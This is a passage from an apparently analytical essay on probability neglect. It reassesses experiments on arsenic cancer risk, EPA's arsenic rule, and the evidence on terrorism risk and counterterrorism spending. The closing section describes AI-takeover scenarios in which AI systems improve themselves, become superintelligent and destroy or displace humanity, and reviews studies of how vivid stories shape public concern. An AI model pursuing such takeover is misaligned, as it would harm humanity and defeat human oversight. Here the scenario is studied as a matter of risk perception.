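As Sunstein had predicted, the tenfold increase in risk raised the amount students offered by a smaller percentage when the cancer was described in gruesome terms. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, but he calls it "highly suggestive". He overstates the result when he writes that probability had "little effect" on students who read the gruesome version, since they offered 81% more for the larger risk.

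The two rises are almost the same in dollars. Percentages are the better comparison because the benchmark is a proportional rise, but adding a fixed amount to both prices lowers the percentage. The gruesome wording added $62 to the average price at the lower risk and $47 at the higher one. Adding $62 to both of the plain averates would give $133 and $256, a rise of 93%, which is close to the 81% that Sunstein found. A fixed amount of dread, or a wish to show that one found the description horrible, would therefore explain most of the result even if the wording did not make students pay less attention to the odds.

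The experiment was also far too small. Sunstein analysed the dollar amounts, and his test results imply that individual answers had a standard deviation of about $195, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −$155 to $185 for the $15 difference between the two rises. Even if the gruesome description had made students ignore probability completely, so that the rise fell from $123 to nothing, an experiment of this size would have detected the change only about 30% of the time. If the spread of answers grows in proportion to the average, an experiment would need about 950 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in ratios as large as Sunstein's.

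### Seven boxes to tick

The medians rose fourfold for the plain cancer and not at all for the gruesome one, which looks like better evidence for neglect, but Sunstein warns against relying on them because the students had so few amounts to choose from. If students ticked the nearest amount, anyone willing to pay between $75 and $150 would have ticked $100. The median student could then have been willing to pay $80 to remove the smaller gruesome risk and $145 to remove the larger one, and both medians would still have been $100.

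The list also had no amounts between $0 and $25. Paying $25 to remove a 1 in 1,000,000 risk implies that preventing one cancer is worth $25 million. New York shoppers seem to have been willing to pay about $4 to avoid a risk of that size from Alar. Someone who would pay $4 to remove the smaller arsenic risk and $40 to remove the larger one responds to probability exactly as the benchmark requires. But on Sunstein's form, she would have to tick $0 or $25 for the first and $50 for the second.

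The top option, "$800 or more", may have hidden some very high prices. The gruesome wording multiplied the average price by 1.87 at the lower risk. If it had done the same at the higher risk, the average there would have been $363 instead of $241. Four of the 23 students in that group could account for the difference if they ticked the top option but would have paid about $1,500. Sunstein did not publish the individual answers, so readers cannot check how many students chose that option.

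Two other features of the question might have weakened the contrast Sunstein was looking for. He suspects that the word "cancer" frightened people even without the gruesome details. He also lists arsenic, along with nuclear power, among the things people dislike so strongly that they hardly think about probability. If he is right, the students who read the plain description were already reacting to a vivid danger, and the gruesome details made it only slightly more frightening. A better comparison would have used an unfamiliar chemical that causes a mild illness.

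Finally, every student was paying to remove the risk entirely. Sunstein notes that people pay extra to get rid of the last bit of a risk. This premium may be about the same whether the risk was 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000, which would help explain why even the students who read the plain description offered less than three times as much to remove ten times the risk.

### The same question at Harvard

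In 2008, Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked 67 Harvard Law School students the same question. The table shows the average price at each risk and the ratio between the two prices. The last row combines the answers from both universities.

| Students | Plain description | Ratio | Gruesome description | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago (83) | $71 to $194 | 2.7 | $133 to $241 | 1.8 |
| Harvard (67) | $59 to $241 | 4.1 | $212 to $250 | 1.2 |
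| Both (150) | $65 to $219 | 3.4 | $165 to $244 | 1.5 |

The Harvard result is much clearer, and it holds whether one compares ratios or dollars. The average price rose by $182 when the cancer was described plainly and by only $38 when it was described as gruesome. Only the first rise was highly significant. Sunstein and Zeckhauser report that the difference between the two rises was also highly significant, but they don't give a figure for that test.

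The idea that dread adds a fixed amount to the price fits these answers less well than the ones from Chicago, because the gruesome wording added $152 to the average price at the lower risk and only $9 at the higher one. But the list of amounts is a bigger problem here. The gruesome wording made the average price at the lower risk about 3.6 times as high. The same proportional increase at the higher risk would have raised the average to about $860, but the highest amount on the form was "$800 or more", so students could not have recorded an equal effect even if they felt one. Still, the median for the higher risk with the gruesome wording was only $100, so the upper limit can't explain why the typical student offered so little.

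When the two experiments are pooled, the tenfold increase in risk raised the average answer by a factor 2.3 times as large among students who read the plain description as among those who read the gruesome one. If the answers at both universities were about equally variable relative to their averages, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.1 to 4.6. In dollars, the pooled difference between the two groups' increases is $74, with an interval from about −$50 to $200. The evidence somewhat supports Sunstein's prediction if ratios are the right measure, but it comes from 150 students answering a hypothetical question on a form that distorted their answers.

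In the abstract of their 2011 article, Sunstein and Zeckhauser write that willingness to pay to avoid the vividly described cancer "did not vary" with the risk. At Harvard, the average rose by 18% while the median fell from $200 to $100. With only 15 students in one group and 13 in the other, these results don't establish that willingness to pay stayed the same. They are compatible with anything from a halving to a near tripling. They do rule out a tenfold rise, so the students were much less sensitive to probability than the standard theory requires.

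Sunstein and Zeckhauser's summary of the Chicago results has a similar problem. Both the article and their shorter chapter give only the medians, which were $100 at both risks for the gruesome cancer, and leave out the averages, which rose by 81%. They do acknowledge that the Chicago sample was too small for firm conclusions.

The abstract makes a similar claim about electric shocks, which also concerns the Harvard students rather than the 2001 study of imagined shocks. The students said how much they would have to be paid to accept a real shock. Their median answer for an immediate shock was $50 whether the chance was 1% or 100%, although the average was about twice as high when the shock was certain.

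### From 50 parts per billion to 10

In January 2001, three days before leaving office, the Clinton administration moved to lower the legal limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The Bush administration immediately suspended the new limit, then reinstated it after a public outcry. Sunstein and Zeckhauser use the episode to illustrate how governments respond to fear of unlikely harms. They argue that officials are more likely to act when they expect to be blamed for doing nothing, as the Bush administration found.

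As at Love Canal, the outcry is weak evidence that anyone neglected probability, because Sunstein and Zeckhauser do not report how large the protesters thought the risk was. Officials also had more than the outcry to consider. In 2001, the National Research Council reviewed the health evidence and EPA's risk assessment for the rule, according to the chronology on the page for the agency's *IRIS Toxicological Review of Inorganic Arsenic* (2025).

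The risk was also much larger than the ones for which Sunstein and Zeckhauser usually blame probability neglect. In its assessment *Arsenic, Inorganic*, last updated in 1995, EPA estimated that each part per billion adds 5 in 100,000 to a person's lifetime risk of cancer. That works out to 1 in 400 at the old limit and 1 in 2,000 at the new one. The first risk is above the 1 in 1,000 that the Supreme Court thought might be significant in the benzene case, and both are above 1 in 10,000, the most that EPA's programmes usually accept.

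Sunstein had already studied the choice facing EPA in *The Arithmetic of Arsenic* (2001), and he drew on that work for his experiment. Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe the risks in the questions as close to the agency's figures, but this is true only if the risks are yearly. EPA associated water at the new limit with a lifetime risk of 1 in 2,000, which is about 0.7 in 100,000 per year and so close to the larger risk in the questions, 1 in 100,000. If the students took the figures as lifetime risks, they were putting a price on risks 50 to 500 times smaller than EPA's. A student who thought a lifetime risk of 1 in 1,000,000 was not worth worrying about might have worried about one of 1 in 2,000.

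### What each prevented cancer costs

Whether the rule was an overreaction depends on its cost as well as on the risk. Most American tap water was never affected, because it contains about 2 parts per billion on average. But according to EPA, about 12% of groundwater sources in the western United States exceed 20 parts per billion. Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite an estimate that the new limit would cost a household 86 cents a year in the largest water districts and $163 in some very small ones. Households in small towns pay more because there are fewer of them to share the high cost of a treatment plant.

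If a household of 2.5 people has water with 20 parts per billion of arsenic and the rule cuts this to 10, each person's lifetime risk of cancer falls by 5 in 10,000 on the 1995 estimate. Spread over 70 years, that is 1.8 in 100,000 per year for the household. Dividing the yearly cost by that figure gives the cost of preventing one cancer. The table also includes the result for EPA's more recent risk estimate of 18 in 10,000 for bladder and lung cancer combined.

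| Reduction in lifetime cancer risk | Cost per cancer, largest districts | Cost per cancer, very small districts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 10,000 (1995 estimate) | $48,000 | $9.1 million |
| 18 in 10,000 (2025 estimate) | $13,000 | $2.5 million |

At the illustrative value of $2 million used for Love Canal, the rule was well worth its cost in big cities, even on the old estimate. It was hard to justify in the smallest districts, particularly since the 1995 figure was for skin cancer, which is less often fatal than lung or bladder cancer. Cancers also take years to develop, while households start paying immediately. If society discounts future benefits by 3% a year, a 20-year delay multiplies the cost per cancer prevented by 1.8.

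Sunstein and Zeckhauser recognise this difference between districts, and suggest that cost-benefit analysis would justify a much stricter limit in large districts than in small ones. This criticism of the rule is sensible but has little to do with probability neglect. The rule may cost too much in small towns because it sets a single limit for places with very different costs. A regulator who took full account of probabilities and costs might still choose a single limit for simplicity, or because it seems unfair to give people in small towns more dangerous water.

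The students' answers would have justified the rule almost everywhere. Those who read the plain description of the larger risk offered a median of $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of cancer. This implies that preventing one cancer is worth $10 million, more than the $9.1 million it would cost in very small districts. The comparison is a poor guide to the right policy, because students who were not spending real money probably offered too much. But it does mean that a strict limit could win support without the gruesome description.

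### The 2025 assessment and its critics

EPA's latest assessment makes the rule look better than it did in 2001. The agency published it in January 2025, after more than two decades of drafts and outside reviews. For people who drink water with 10 parts per billion of arsenic all their lives, EPA estimates the following extra cases of disease.

| Disease | Extra cases per 10,000 people |
|---|---|
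| Bladder cancer | 7.9 |
| Lung cancer | 10.1 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 110 |
| Diabetes | 129 |

The combined risk of the two cancers is about 1 in 560, 18 times the highest risk that EPA's programmes usually accept. Heart disease and diabetes are far more common than either cancer, so a modest proportional increase in them produces many more cases. EPA puts the evidence that arsenic can cause these two diseases in its strongest category. It also considers arsenic likely to harm newborns and to impair children's mental development.

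If cutting arsenic from 20 parts per billion to 10 prevents as many cases of heart disease as EPA attributes to the first 10, the cost in very small districts falls to about $410,000 per case, even if the rule has no other benefits. That assumption is quite uncertain, because the estimates come from statistical models that combine many studies, some of which involved people who drank much more arsenic than most Americans do. However, most of the studies included exposures in the American range, so the assessment did not simply extrapolate from heavily poisoned populations.

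Industry opposed the assessment immediately. The Arsenic Science Task Force (2025), which describes itself as an informal organisation of arsenic stakeholders, wrote to EPA's new head asking the agency to withdraw it. The group argued that the way arsenic acts in the body implies a safe threshold, and that Americans' exposure is below it. It also complained that EPA had ignored or downgraded studies that disagreed with the agency's approach, and warned that stricter limits based on the assessment would cost billions of dollars.

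The threshold matters most because, if it exists and is as high as the group believes, reducing arsenic from 20 parts per billion to 10 prevents no disease, and the rule wastes money everywhere. The letter cites no studies to support the claim that the threshold exists. The group's other main statistic is that the new cancer value is 21 times as strict as the one from 1995. This is correct for the values that regulators use, but the new value is an upper bound on the risk per unit of dose. EPA's average estimate of the cancer risk from water at the legal limit rose from 5 in 10,000 to 18 in 10,000, less than a fourfold increase.

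The dispute has since spread to EPA's whole programme for assessing chemicals, the Integrated Risk Information System. On 27 April 2026, the agency's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, ordered a review of past decisions that relied on the programme. *EPA Directed a Shift Away from Using IRIS Values* (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2026) reports that he cited complaints that the programme's cautious methods had "inflated" concern about risks. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that states using the programme's values must now decide whether to keep them or develop their own. Environmental scientists told ProPublica that the review could extend even to long-settled standards, including the one for arsenic. Fotouhi's memo does not itself change the arsenic limit of 10 parts per billion.

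Fotouhi's complaint resembles one that Sunstein and Zeckhauser make about environmental regulation in general. When scientists make a cautious assumption at every step, the final estimate can be far above the true average risk, and a regulator who uses it will overreact even while paying close attention to probability. The objection applies less to the costs per cancer calculated here, because EPA's figures of 7.9 and 10.1 are averages, not upper bounds. But a model's average can still be wrong if, for example, the model leaves out a real threshold.

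One way to account for that doubt is to multiply the benefits by the chance that EPA is right. If the chance is 50%, the expected cost of preventing one cancer doubles, to about $27,000 in the largest districts and $5 million in very small ones. In the largest districts, the rule would be worth its cost even if EPA had only a 1% chance of being right and the rule otherwise prevented nothing, because the expected cost per cancer prevented would be $1.3 million. In the smallest districts, whether the rule is worth its cost depends heavily on heart disease. If preventing a case of heart disease is worth $500,000, and cancers and diabetes are not counted, the chance that EPA is right about heart disease has to be above about 80%. Including the cancers at $2 million each lowers the required chance to about 50%, assuming that EPA is either right about both diseases or wrong about both.

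## Terrorism

Terrorists use fear to affect far more people than they could kill. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), Sunstein argues that they succeed partly because people picture an attack and pay little attention to how unlikely it is. He writes that terrorists have a "working knowledge" of probability neglect and that the fear they cause can greatly exceed the expected harm. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, fear of flying led more Americans to drive, which increased road deaths.

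The people who drove may have believed that more hijackings were coming, so their choice doesn't show that they ignored the odds. To test Sunstein's claim, researchers have to compare how people respond to attacks that differ in probability.

### Insurance against terrorism alone

In a famous study from eight years before 9/11, *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) asked people how much they would pay for imaginary insurance policies. People would pay more for flight insurance that covered losses from terrorism than for flight insurance that covered losses from any cause. The second policy also covers terrorism, so it can't be worth less.

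The usual explanation is that "terrorism" calls up an image and "any cause" does not. Suppose a traveller is considering a policy that pays $1 million if she dies on her flight. If it covers death from "any cause", she thinks of nothing in particular and guesses that the chance is 1 in 2 million. If it covers only terrorism, she pictures a hijacking and guesses 1 in 1 million. If she multiplies each guess by the payout, the "any cause" policy is worth 50 cents to her and the terrorism policy is worth $1. Her guesses contradict each other, because "any cause" includes terrorism, but she has used each one correctly to value the policy.

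A participant who ignored probability altogether would have offered the same price for both policies, because they pay the same amount if she dies. The result shows that an image can raise people's estimates of a risk, which is the availability heuristic again, or perhaps make a death seem worse. It doesn't show that people are insensitive to a probability they have been told. To test that, Johnson and colleagues would have had to state different chances of a terrorist attack and see whether the prices changed.

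Johnson and colleagues also found that people would pay more for hospital insurance covering "any disease or accident" than for insurance covering a stay "for any reason". Disease and accidents are ordinary worries, so a specific image seems to be enough to raise what people will pay, even if it isn't frightening.

### Budgets, blame and likelihood

McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, tested more directly whether people consider the likelihood of an attack. They first asked 60 students how the US Department of Homeland Security should set its budget. Of these, 55% wanted it to balance the likelihood of attacks against their consequences, and only 17% wanted it to concentrate on the most severe attacks.

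The researchers then asked people to rate particular attacks, such as a truck bomb or the release of nerve gas in an office building. One group was about 300 members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose profession is to weigh outcomes by their probabilities. Each member rated either the likelihood of 14 attacks or how much they would blame the government for failing to prevent each one, and then said how much priority each attack should get in the budget. Members of the public rated a different set of 12 attacks.

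The table shows how closely each attack's average budget priority followed its other ratings. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| Who set the priorities | Likelihood | Blame | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision analysts | 0.10 | 0.89 | Not asked |
| Public, first survey | −0.41 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Public, second survey | −0.03 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Public, shown a ranking of likelihood | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

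In the first three rows, people did not give higher priority to attacks that they or others considered more likely. McGraw and colleagues interpret this as probability neglect, even among experts. But people who used probabilities perfectly could produce similar correlations if the attacks differed much more in severity than in likelihood. One of the 12 scenarios was a chlorine explosion that would kill 17,500 people, and another was a series of small bombs that would kill 100. Someone who multiplied deaths by probability would prioritize the chlorine explosion unless the bombs were more than 175 times as likely. Their priorities would follow severity closely and might be negatively correlated with likelihood, as the public's were in the first survey.

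McGraw and colleagues tried to allow for this by checking whether likelihood and severity together predicted priorities better than severity alone. Adding likelihood didn't improve the prediction, but a seven-point scale can't capture a 175-fold difference, and the analysis covered only 12 attacks. With so few, even the correlations are imprecise. For the decision analysts, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.10 runs from about −0.46 to 0.60. Once the researchers accounted for blame, likelihood did help to predict the analysts' priorities, which counts against strict neglect.

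The last row of the table is the most informative because the researchers varied what participants were told. They told some participants that anti-terrorism experts had ranked the attacks from most to least likely, and showed the rank beside each one. (The ranking came from 20 members of the public.) These participants gave clearly more priority to the attacks near the top. Apparently people can use likelihood when they are shown it, but otherwise tend not to think about it. This looks more like inattention than an inability to consider the odds while frightened.

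The evidence for this change is only suggestive. Each group had about 18 people, and the difference between the two correlations was significant only in a one-sided test, with a p-value of roughly 0.09 in a two-sided test. Participants may also have used the ranking because they assumed the researchers wanted them to. The ranking showed which attacks were likelier but not by how much, so participants could not have used it to calculate an expected loss.

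People who imagined that an attack had happened blamed the government just as much if that attack had been ranked the least likely. In an earlier experiment, 111 Princeton students thought terrorists were more likely to use a truck bomb than a hijacked plane, yet they would blame the government more for the plane. Their greater blame for the plane may be reasonable, because everyone knew after 9/11 that terrorists could hijack planes, and a second such attack might well suggest that officials had failed to fix a known weakness.

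McGraw and colleagues conclude that officials may have to choose between reducing the expected harm from terrorism and preventing the attacks for which the public would blame them most. The researchers suggest giving some officials fixed terms or lifetime appointments, as judges have, so that those officials can ignore blame. They did not survey officials, so this conflict is a prediction about how officials behave. If it is correct, a government could overspend on preventing vivid attacks even when everyone in charge of the budget knew the odds.

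None of these experiments shows that vividness is the cause. The attacks people found most upsetting were mostly also the most severe, and nobody rated a less emotional set of dangers, such as floods, for comparison.

### What law students would pay for safer flights

In the spring of 2002, about seven months after 9/11, Viscusi and Zeckhauser surveyed some 95 students at Harvard Law School (*Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks*, 2003). In one question, they asked how much more the students would pay for a plane ticket if better screening reduced the risk of a terrorist attack. Unlike Johnson and colleagues, they told the students how far the risk would fall.

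| Risk after better screening | Median extra price | Average extra price |
|---|---|---|
| Half the current risk | $20 | $25 |
| 1 in a million per flight | $25 | $38 |
| 1 in 10 million per flight | $27.50 | $53 |
| Zero | $50 | $69 |

Eliminating a risk reduces it by twice as much as halving it does, so on the standard view it should be worth about twice as much. The students would pay 2.5 times as much by the median, or 2.8 times by the mean, so they were at least as sensitive to the size of the reduction as the standard view requires. This is probably partly because people pay extra to eliminate a risk completely, which Viscusi and Zeckhauser call a certainty premium.

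In the two middle rows, the median price rose by only 10% when the remaining risk was ten times smaller. That looks more like neglect, but the value of the screening depends on how much risk it removes, and the students were not told the current level. If they thought it was 10 in a million, the two options would remove 9 and 9.9 in a million, so the second should be worth exactly 10% more. If they thought it was already below 1 in a million, they had no reason to pay anything for the first option. Viscusi and Zeckhauser acknowledge that they can't say whether these prices were rational without the current risk. The groups were also small, with only 12 students answering the question about 1 in a million.

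The prices are high for the risk the students expected. The median student thought that attacks on planes would kill about 76 people in the following year. US airlines carried an average of about 385 million passengers a year from 1970 to 2000, which would make a passenger's risk about 1 in 5 million per flight. Someone who pays $50 to remove that risk is paying about $250 million per death prevented, whereas American officials usually value preventing a death at $6 million to $7 million. The students might have been ignoring the odds, or they might have wanted to protect other people and to avoid being afraid on each flight.

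The students' estimates don't suggest that they confused the worst case with the likely one. The median student put the chance that 4,000 or more people would die at 1 in 20, but expected about 76 deaths. Terrorists had sent anthrax through the post the previous autumn, yet 91% of the students were no more careful with their mail than before. Viscusi and Zeckhauser consider this sensible, because a terrorist was more likely to write to a government official than to a student.

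The survey also covered civil liberties. Students said whether they would accept the profiling of passengers, partly by race and national origin, to avoid a longer queue while staff screened everyone.

| Extra wait for everyone without profiling | Support if profiling singled out others | Support if it singled out the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 45% | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 55% | 52% |
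| 60 minutes | 74% | 56% |

Many students were willing to limit other people's liberties to save themselves time, and few treated the question as one of absolute rights. Support for profiling was lower among nonwhite students. When profiling would single out the respondent and the wait was 10 minutes, 63% of white students accepted it, compared with 25% of nonwhite students.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser were surprised that students who thought terrorism was a bigger risk were no more willing to accept profiling. This probably isn't probability neglect, though it looks like it. The alternative to profiling was to screen everyone, which might stop just as many terrorists, so students who were more worried about attacks had no reason to prefer profiling. The question also required a yes or no answer, which can stay the same over a wide range of risks even when people use the probabilities correctly.

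### How many attacks a budget must prevent

If people neglect the probability of terrorism, the government probably spends too much on preventing it. Political scientist John Mueller and engineer Mark Stewart argue that it does, and blame officials as well as the public. They accuse officials of "various forms of probability neglect", including focusing on worst cases and adding probabilities instead of multiplying them (abstract quoted in Schneier, 2011, *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis*). If a plot requires three steps, each with a 10% chance of success, multiplying gives a 0.1% chance that the plot works, while adding gives 30%.

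Nobody knows how many attacks there would be without any security measures, so Mueller and Stewart turn the question round. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014), they calculate how many attacks there would have to be for the spending to break even:

attacks needed = cost of the measure / (loss per attack × reduction in risk)

By one estimate, the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic counterterrorism by 2010 than before 9/11. In the same analysis, an attack like the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing causes about $500 million in losses, counting closed businesses and cancelled trips as well as deaths and injuries. If the extra spending halves the risk, it breaks even only if there would be 300 such attacks a year without any security measures. It would then prevent 150 of them, avoiding $75 billion in losses.

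The larger the attacks, the fewer the extra $75 billion a year would have to prevent to justify its cost. The table shows how often it would have to prevent an attack of each size, using the losses that Mueller and Stewart assume.

| Attack | Loss | Attacks to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 750 a year |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 150 a year |
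| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 15 a year |
| 9/11 | $200 billion | One every 2.7 years |
| Nuclear bomb at a major port | $1 trillion | One every 13 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | One every 67 years |

Mueller and Stewart found 54 cases in the 12 years after 9/11 in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States. These terrorists killed 19 people. Many of the plots were small, such as leaving a grenade in a shopping centre bin, and the more ambitious plotters mostly lacked the skill to carry out their plans. Mueller and Stewart conclude that the increase in security spending was probably too large, though they think some measures, such as stronger cockpit doors, were worth the money.

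A simpler calculation counts only deaths. The Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) values each life at $15 million, a figure from a study for the Department of Homeland Security. At that value, the $72 billion the government spent in 2016 would have had to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year to be justified. Islamist terrorists had killed about seven people a year in the country since 9/11. Cato, where Mueller is a fellow, is a libertarian think tank that generally favours lower government spending, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

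The result depends heavily on the assumed losses. An earlier version of the calculation, published by Nieman Watchdog, assumed that a bomb like the one that failed in Times Square in 2010 would cause $100 million in losses. On that assumption, the spending would have to counter 1,667 such attacks a year to be justified. In their later article, Mueller and Stewart thought the losses might be about $500 million, which lowered the number to 300.

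### Deterrence, wider losses and nuclear bombs

Defenders of the spending can reply that there are few attacks because the spending works. The 54 known cases don't include people who never began to plan an attack because they expected the police to catch them. But the known cases come to only about 4.5 a year. Even if each would have done as much damage as the Boston bombing, the extra spending would have to deter or stop about 33 times that many attacks to break even.

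Mueller and Stewart also doubt that the government has secretly stopped many serious plots. Officials tend to publicise their successes, and when a *Washington Post* reporter asked for examples of foiled plots, she received none. The authorities sometimes charged suspected terrorists with minor offences and later released them, but none of these people appeared in the later cases. This suggests that there were few committed terrorists among the people the police had noticed, though it is weaker evidence about people the police had never heard of.

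A better defence of counterterrorism spending is that it might prevent a rare disaster. By Mueller and Stewart's estimates, 9/11 did as much damage as 400 Boston bombings, so the number of plots matters less than whether the spending prevents one very large attack. Most of the $200 billion loss from 9/11 was indirect. Deaths accounted for $20 billion and physical damage for $30 billion, while lost economic output came to between $70 billion and $140 billion.

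These wider losses make the law students' prices look less strange. If each of the roughly 385 million passengers a year paid an extra $50, the total would be about $19 billion a year, which is what it would be worth to prevent about one attack on the scale of 9/11 per decade. Students who thought a disaster of that size had a 1 in 20 chance of happening in the next year were therefore offering perhaps twice its expected cost, rather than the 40 times that counting deaths alone suggests.

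The $200 billion figure also leaves out the wars that followed 9/11. If a similar attack led to another war costing $1 trillion, the extra security spending would break even by preventing one such attack every 16 years. However, a government can decide not to go to war, so the cost of an overreaction is a reason to plan a calmer response as well as to prevent attacks.

Sunstein would also count the public's fear as a harm. If the fear following an attack does more damage than the attack itself, counting only deaths understates the value of preventing attacks. But security spending may not reassure anyone. The Cato Institute points out that Americans' stated concern about terrorism has hardly fallen since 2001 despite the spending, and argues that officials might as well concentrate on saving lives. This is reasonable, although concern might have risen without the spending.

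Nuclear terrorism has no record of past attacks from which to estimate a probability, but the break-even method still shows what someone who supports the spending has to believe. Preventing a $5 trillion explosion at Grand Central Station would justify $75 billion a year only if the spending lowered the annual probability of that explosion by at least 1.5 percentage points. Mueller and Stewart consider such an attack very unlikely, and if they are right, no programme could reduce its probability by that much. Someone who disagrees can focus on the worst case without neglecting its probability, but she would have a stronger case for measures aimed at nuclear material than for the whole budget, most of which has little to do with nuclear bombs.

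### Concern about intentional harm

People might also care more about terrorism because it is intentional. *Priorities for Preventive Action* (Friedman, 2019) takes this view, much as Sunstein's cultural critics did over Love Canal. Friedman surveyed 3,000 Americans about 100 dangers, from cancer to volcanic eruptions. He showed each person two dangers at a time and asked, for example, which killed more Americans, which was more unfair to its victims, or which the government should spend more to reduce.

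People knew roughly which dangers were deadlier. They correctly chose the deadlier one 72% of the time, and the correlation between perceived and actual deaths was 0.82. They ranked terrorism 51st for deaths, close to bicycle accidents and tornadoes, but third for government spending, behind only cancer and heart disease. They also ranked it second for unfairness, after child abuse, and second for the government's responsibility to protect people, after nuclear war.

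Friedman then estimated how much each of these judgments contributed to people's spending priorities. Other things being equal, if people picked one danger as more unfair 10 percentage points more often than they picked another, they also picked it for spending about 4 points more often. The figure was 3.4 points for responsibility but only about 1 point for harm. Perceived harm alone explained 33% of the variation in spending priorities, while harm, unfairness and responsibility together explained 83%. Terrorism got almost exactly the priority that these three judgments predicted.

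Friedman concludes that values explain people's priorities better than mistakes do. He lists probability neglect among the biases that distort people's estimates of a danger. But someone can estimate a probability accurately and still neglect it. People who know that terrorism kills few Americans, and still want to spend heavily on preventing it, are behaving as Sunstein would expect. The survey is good evidence against the idea that people simply overestimate how many Americans terrorists kill, but much weaker evidence against probability neglect.

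Some of Friedman's results favour his explanation over Sunstein's. He also asked which dangers worried people more, and worry did not clearly predict spending priorities once he accounted for the other judgments. If fear were driving the demand for security, worry probably would have predicted them. But people may call terrorism unfair because it frightens them, or to justify spending they already support. Friedman notes that his results are correlations and that people might form these judgments in either of these ways.

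People ranked terrorism first among the 100 dangers for how likely it was to get worse, and this belief also predicted their priorities. Some people may therefore want more spending because they expect many more attacks, which means they are considering probability, even if they are wrong about the trend.

The break-even method can also account for a preference for preventing intentional harm. The study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested valuing a death from terrorism at about twice the usual amount, which only halves the number of deaths a programme must prevent to break even. If a death from terrorism were valued at 100 times the usual amount, or about $700 million, spending $72 billion a year would still have to prevent about 100 deaths a year. That value could justify the spending, but few people would endorse it if they had to choose between saving one person from terrorists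 and 100 from car crashes.

However much someone values preventing an intentional death, she should still pay more to prevent ten than one. Friedman compared different dangers at a single time, so he could not tell whether people would want less spending on terrorism if it became rarer. A better test would give separate groups different figures for annual deaths from terrorism, and do the same for a danger that nobody causes intentionally.

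### Concern as attacks become rarer

The years after 9/11 provide a rough test of whether concern about terrorism follows the number of deaths. Terrorists killed almost 3,000 people in 2001, but over the next decade and a half, Islamist terrorists killed about seven people a year in the United States. The Cato Institute found that concern hardly fell. In polls that Friedman cites, about half of Americans were consistently very or somewhat worried that terrorists would kill someone in their family.

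People's worry does not seem to have matched their estimates of likelihood. Most people in the same polls thought an attack in the near future was not too likely or not at all likely. This fits the risk-as-feelings account, in which worry depends on what people can picture and hardly changes with the odds. But "somewhat worried" is a vague answer that people could give at almost any level of risk. Terrorism also usually ranked low when pollsters asked about the country's most important problems, so the steady worry did not mean that people considered it the top priority.

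People also appear to adjust. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) found that, two months after 9/11, Americans' estimates of their risk from terrorism depended on whether they lived within 100 miles of the attack in New York, while their estimates of everyday risks, such as violent crime, did not. Kunreuther (2009), in *Commentary on Terrorism and Risk Communication*, argues that people grow complacent about disasters that don't happen again and come to think that another attack won't affect them. He and the Cato Institute may both be right, because people can tell a pollster they are worried long after they have stopped taking precautions.

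Even steady worry about terrorism would not prove that people neglect probability, because a run of quiet years is weak evidence of the chance of a rare disaster. At seven deaths a year, it would take over 400 years to equal the toll of 9/11. If attacks on that scale happened once every 50 years on average, the chance of seeing none in 15 years would be about 74%, and the expected toll would still be about 60 deaths a year. Someone who believed this in 2002 would have had little reason to change that estimate by 2017.

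## How vivid stories about AI takeover change judgments of risk

Unlike terrorism, AI takeover has no past cases, so people must rely on stories to picture it. Two prominent examples from 2025 are *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. El Louadi (2025) criticises both in *Humanity in the Age of AI* and identifies three steps they share: AI systems improve themselves at an accelerating rate, become superintelligent (far more capable than people at almost everything), and then destroy or displace humanity because their goals conflict with ours.

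Writers often fill in the last step with striking details. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) mentions swarms of nanomachines that take people apart molecule by molecule. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an arts and humanities scholar says that "very vivid pictures" make superintelligence easy to talk about but don't show that it poses the greatest risk.

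A vivid story about AI takeover could make takeover seem more likely, make it matter more to people, or make them pay less attention to its probability. Researchers have mostly measured people's concern, probability estimates or support for policy. Several of the best experiments used stories about something other than takeover.

### Concern about AI

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports the most direct test of vividness, a study that Tabi Ward led as her honours thesis. The researchers wrote several short stories about AI, each in two versions. One version followed an individual victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the US, the UK and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

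Concern rose whichever story people read, but it ended 0.06 higher among those who had read about an individual (p = 0.016), a tiny difference on any ordinary rating scale. Readers also rated the stories about individuals as more vivid. When the researchers adjusted for those ratings, the difference fell to 0.02, which chance could easily produce. They conclude that vividness explains the effect. This is plausible, but people who found a story alarming may have called it vivid for that reason.

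The stories covered biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons, but not takeover. The most compelling one described a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, and it was the only one not based on a news report. A hypothetical harm can evidently move people, at least when they can picture a single victim.

Adding detail had no clear effect in an experiment on the Clearer Thinking website. In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes how 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 AI issues from 0 to 4 in October 2025. About half read a one-sentence definition of each issue, while the others also read a longer description with examples. In one longer description, which concerned takeover, readers were asked to imagine a billion AIs, each smarter than any human, and an AI that might have to take over all the planet's resources because its inventor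 had told it to make as much money as possible.

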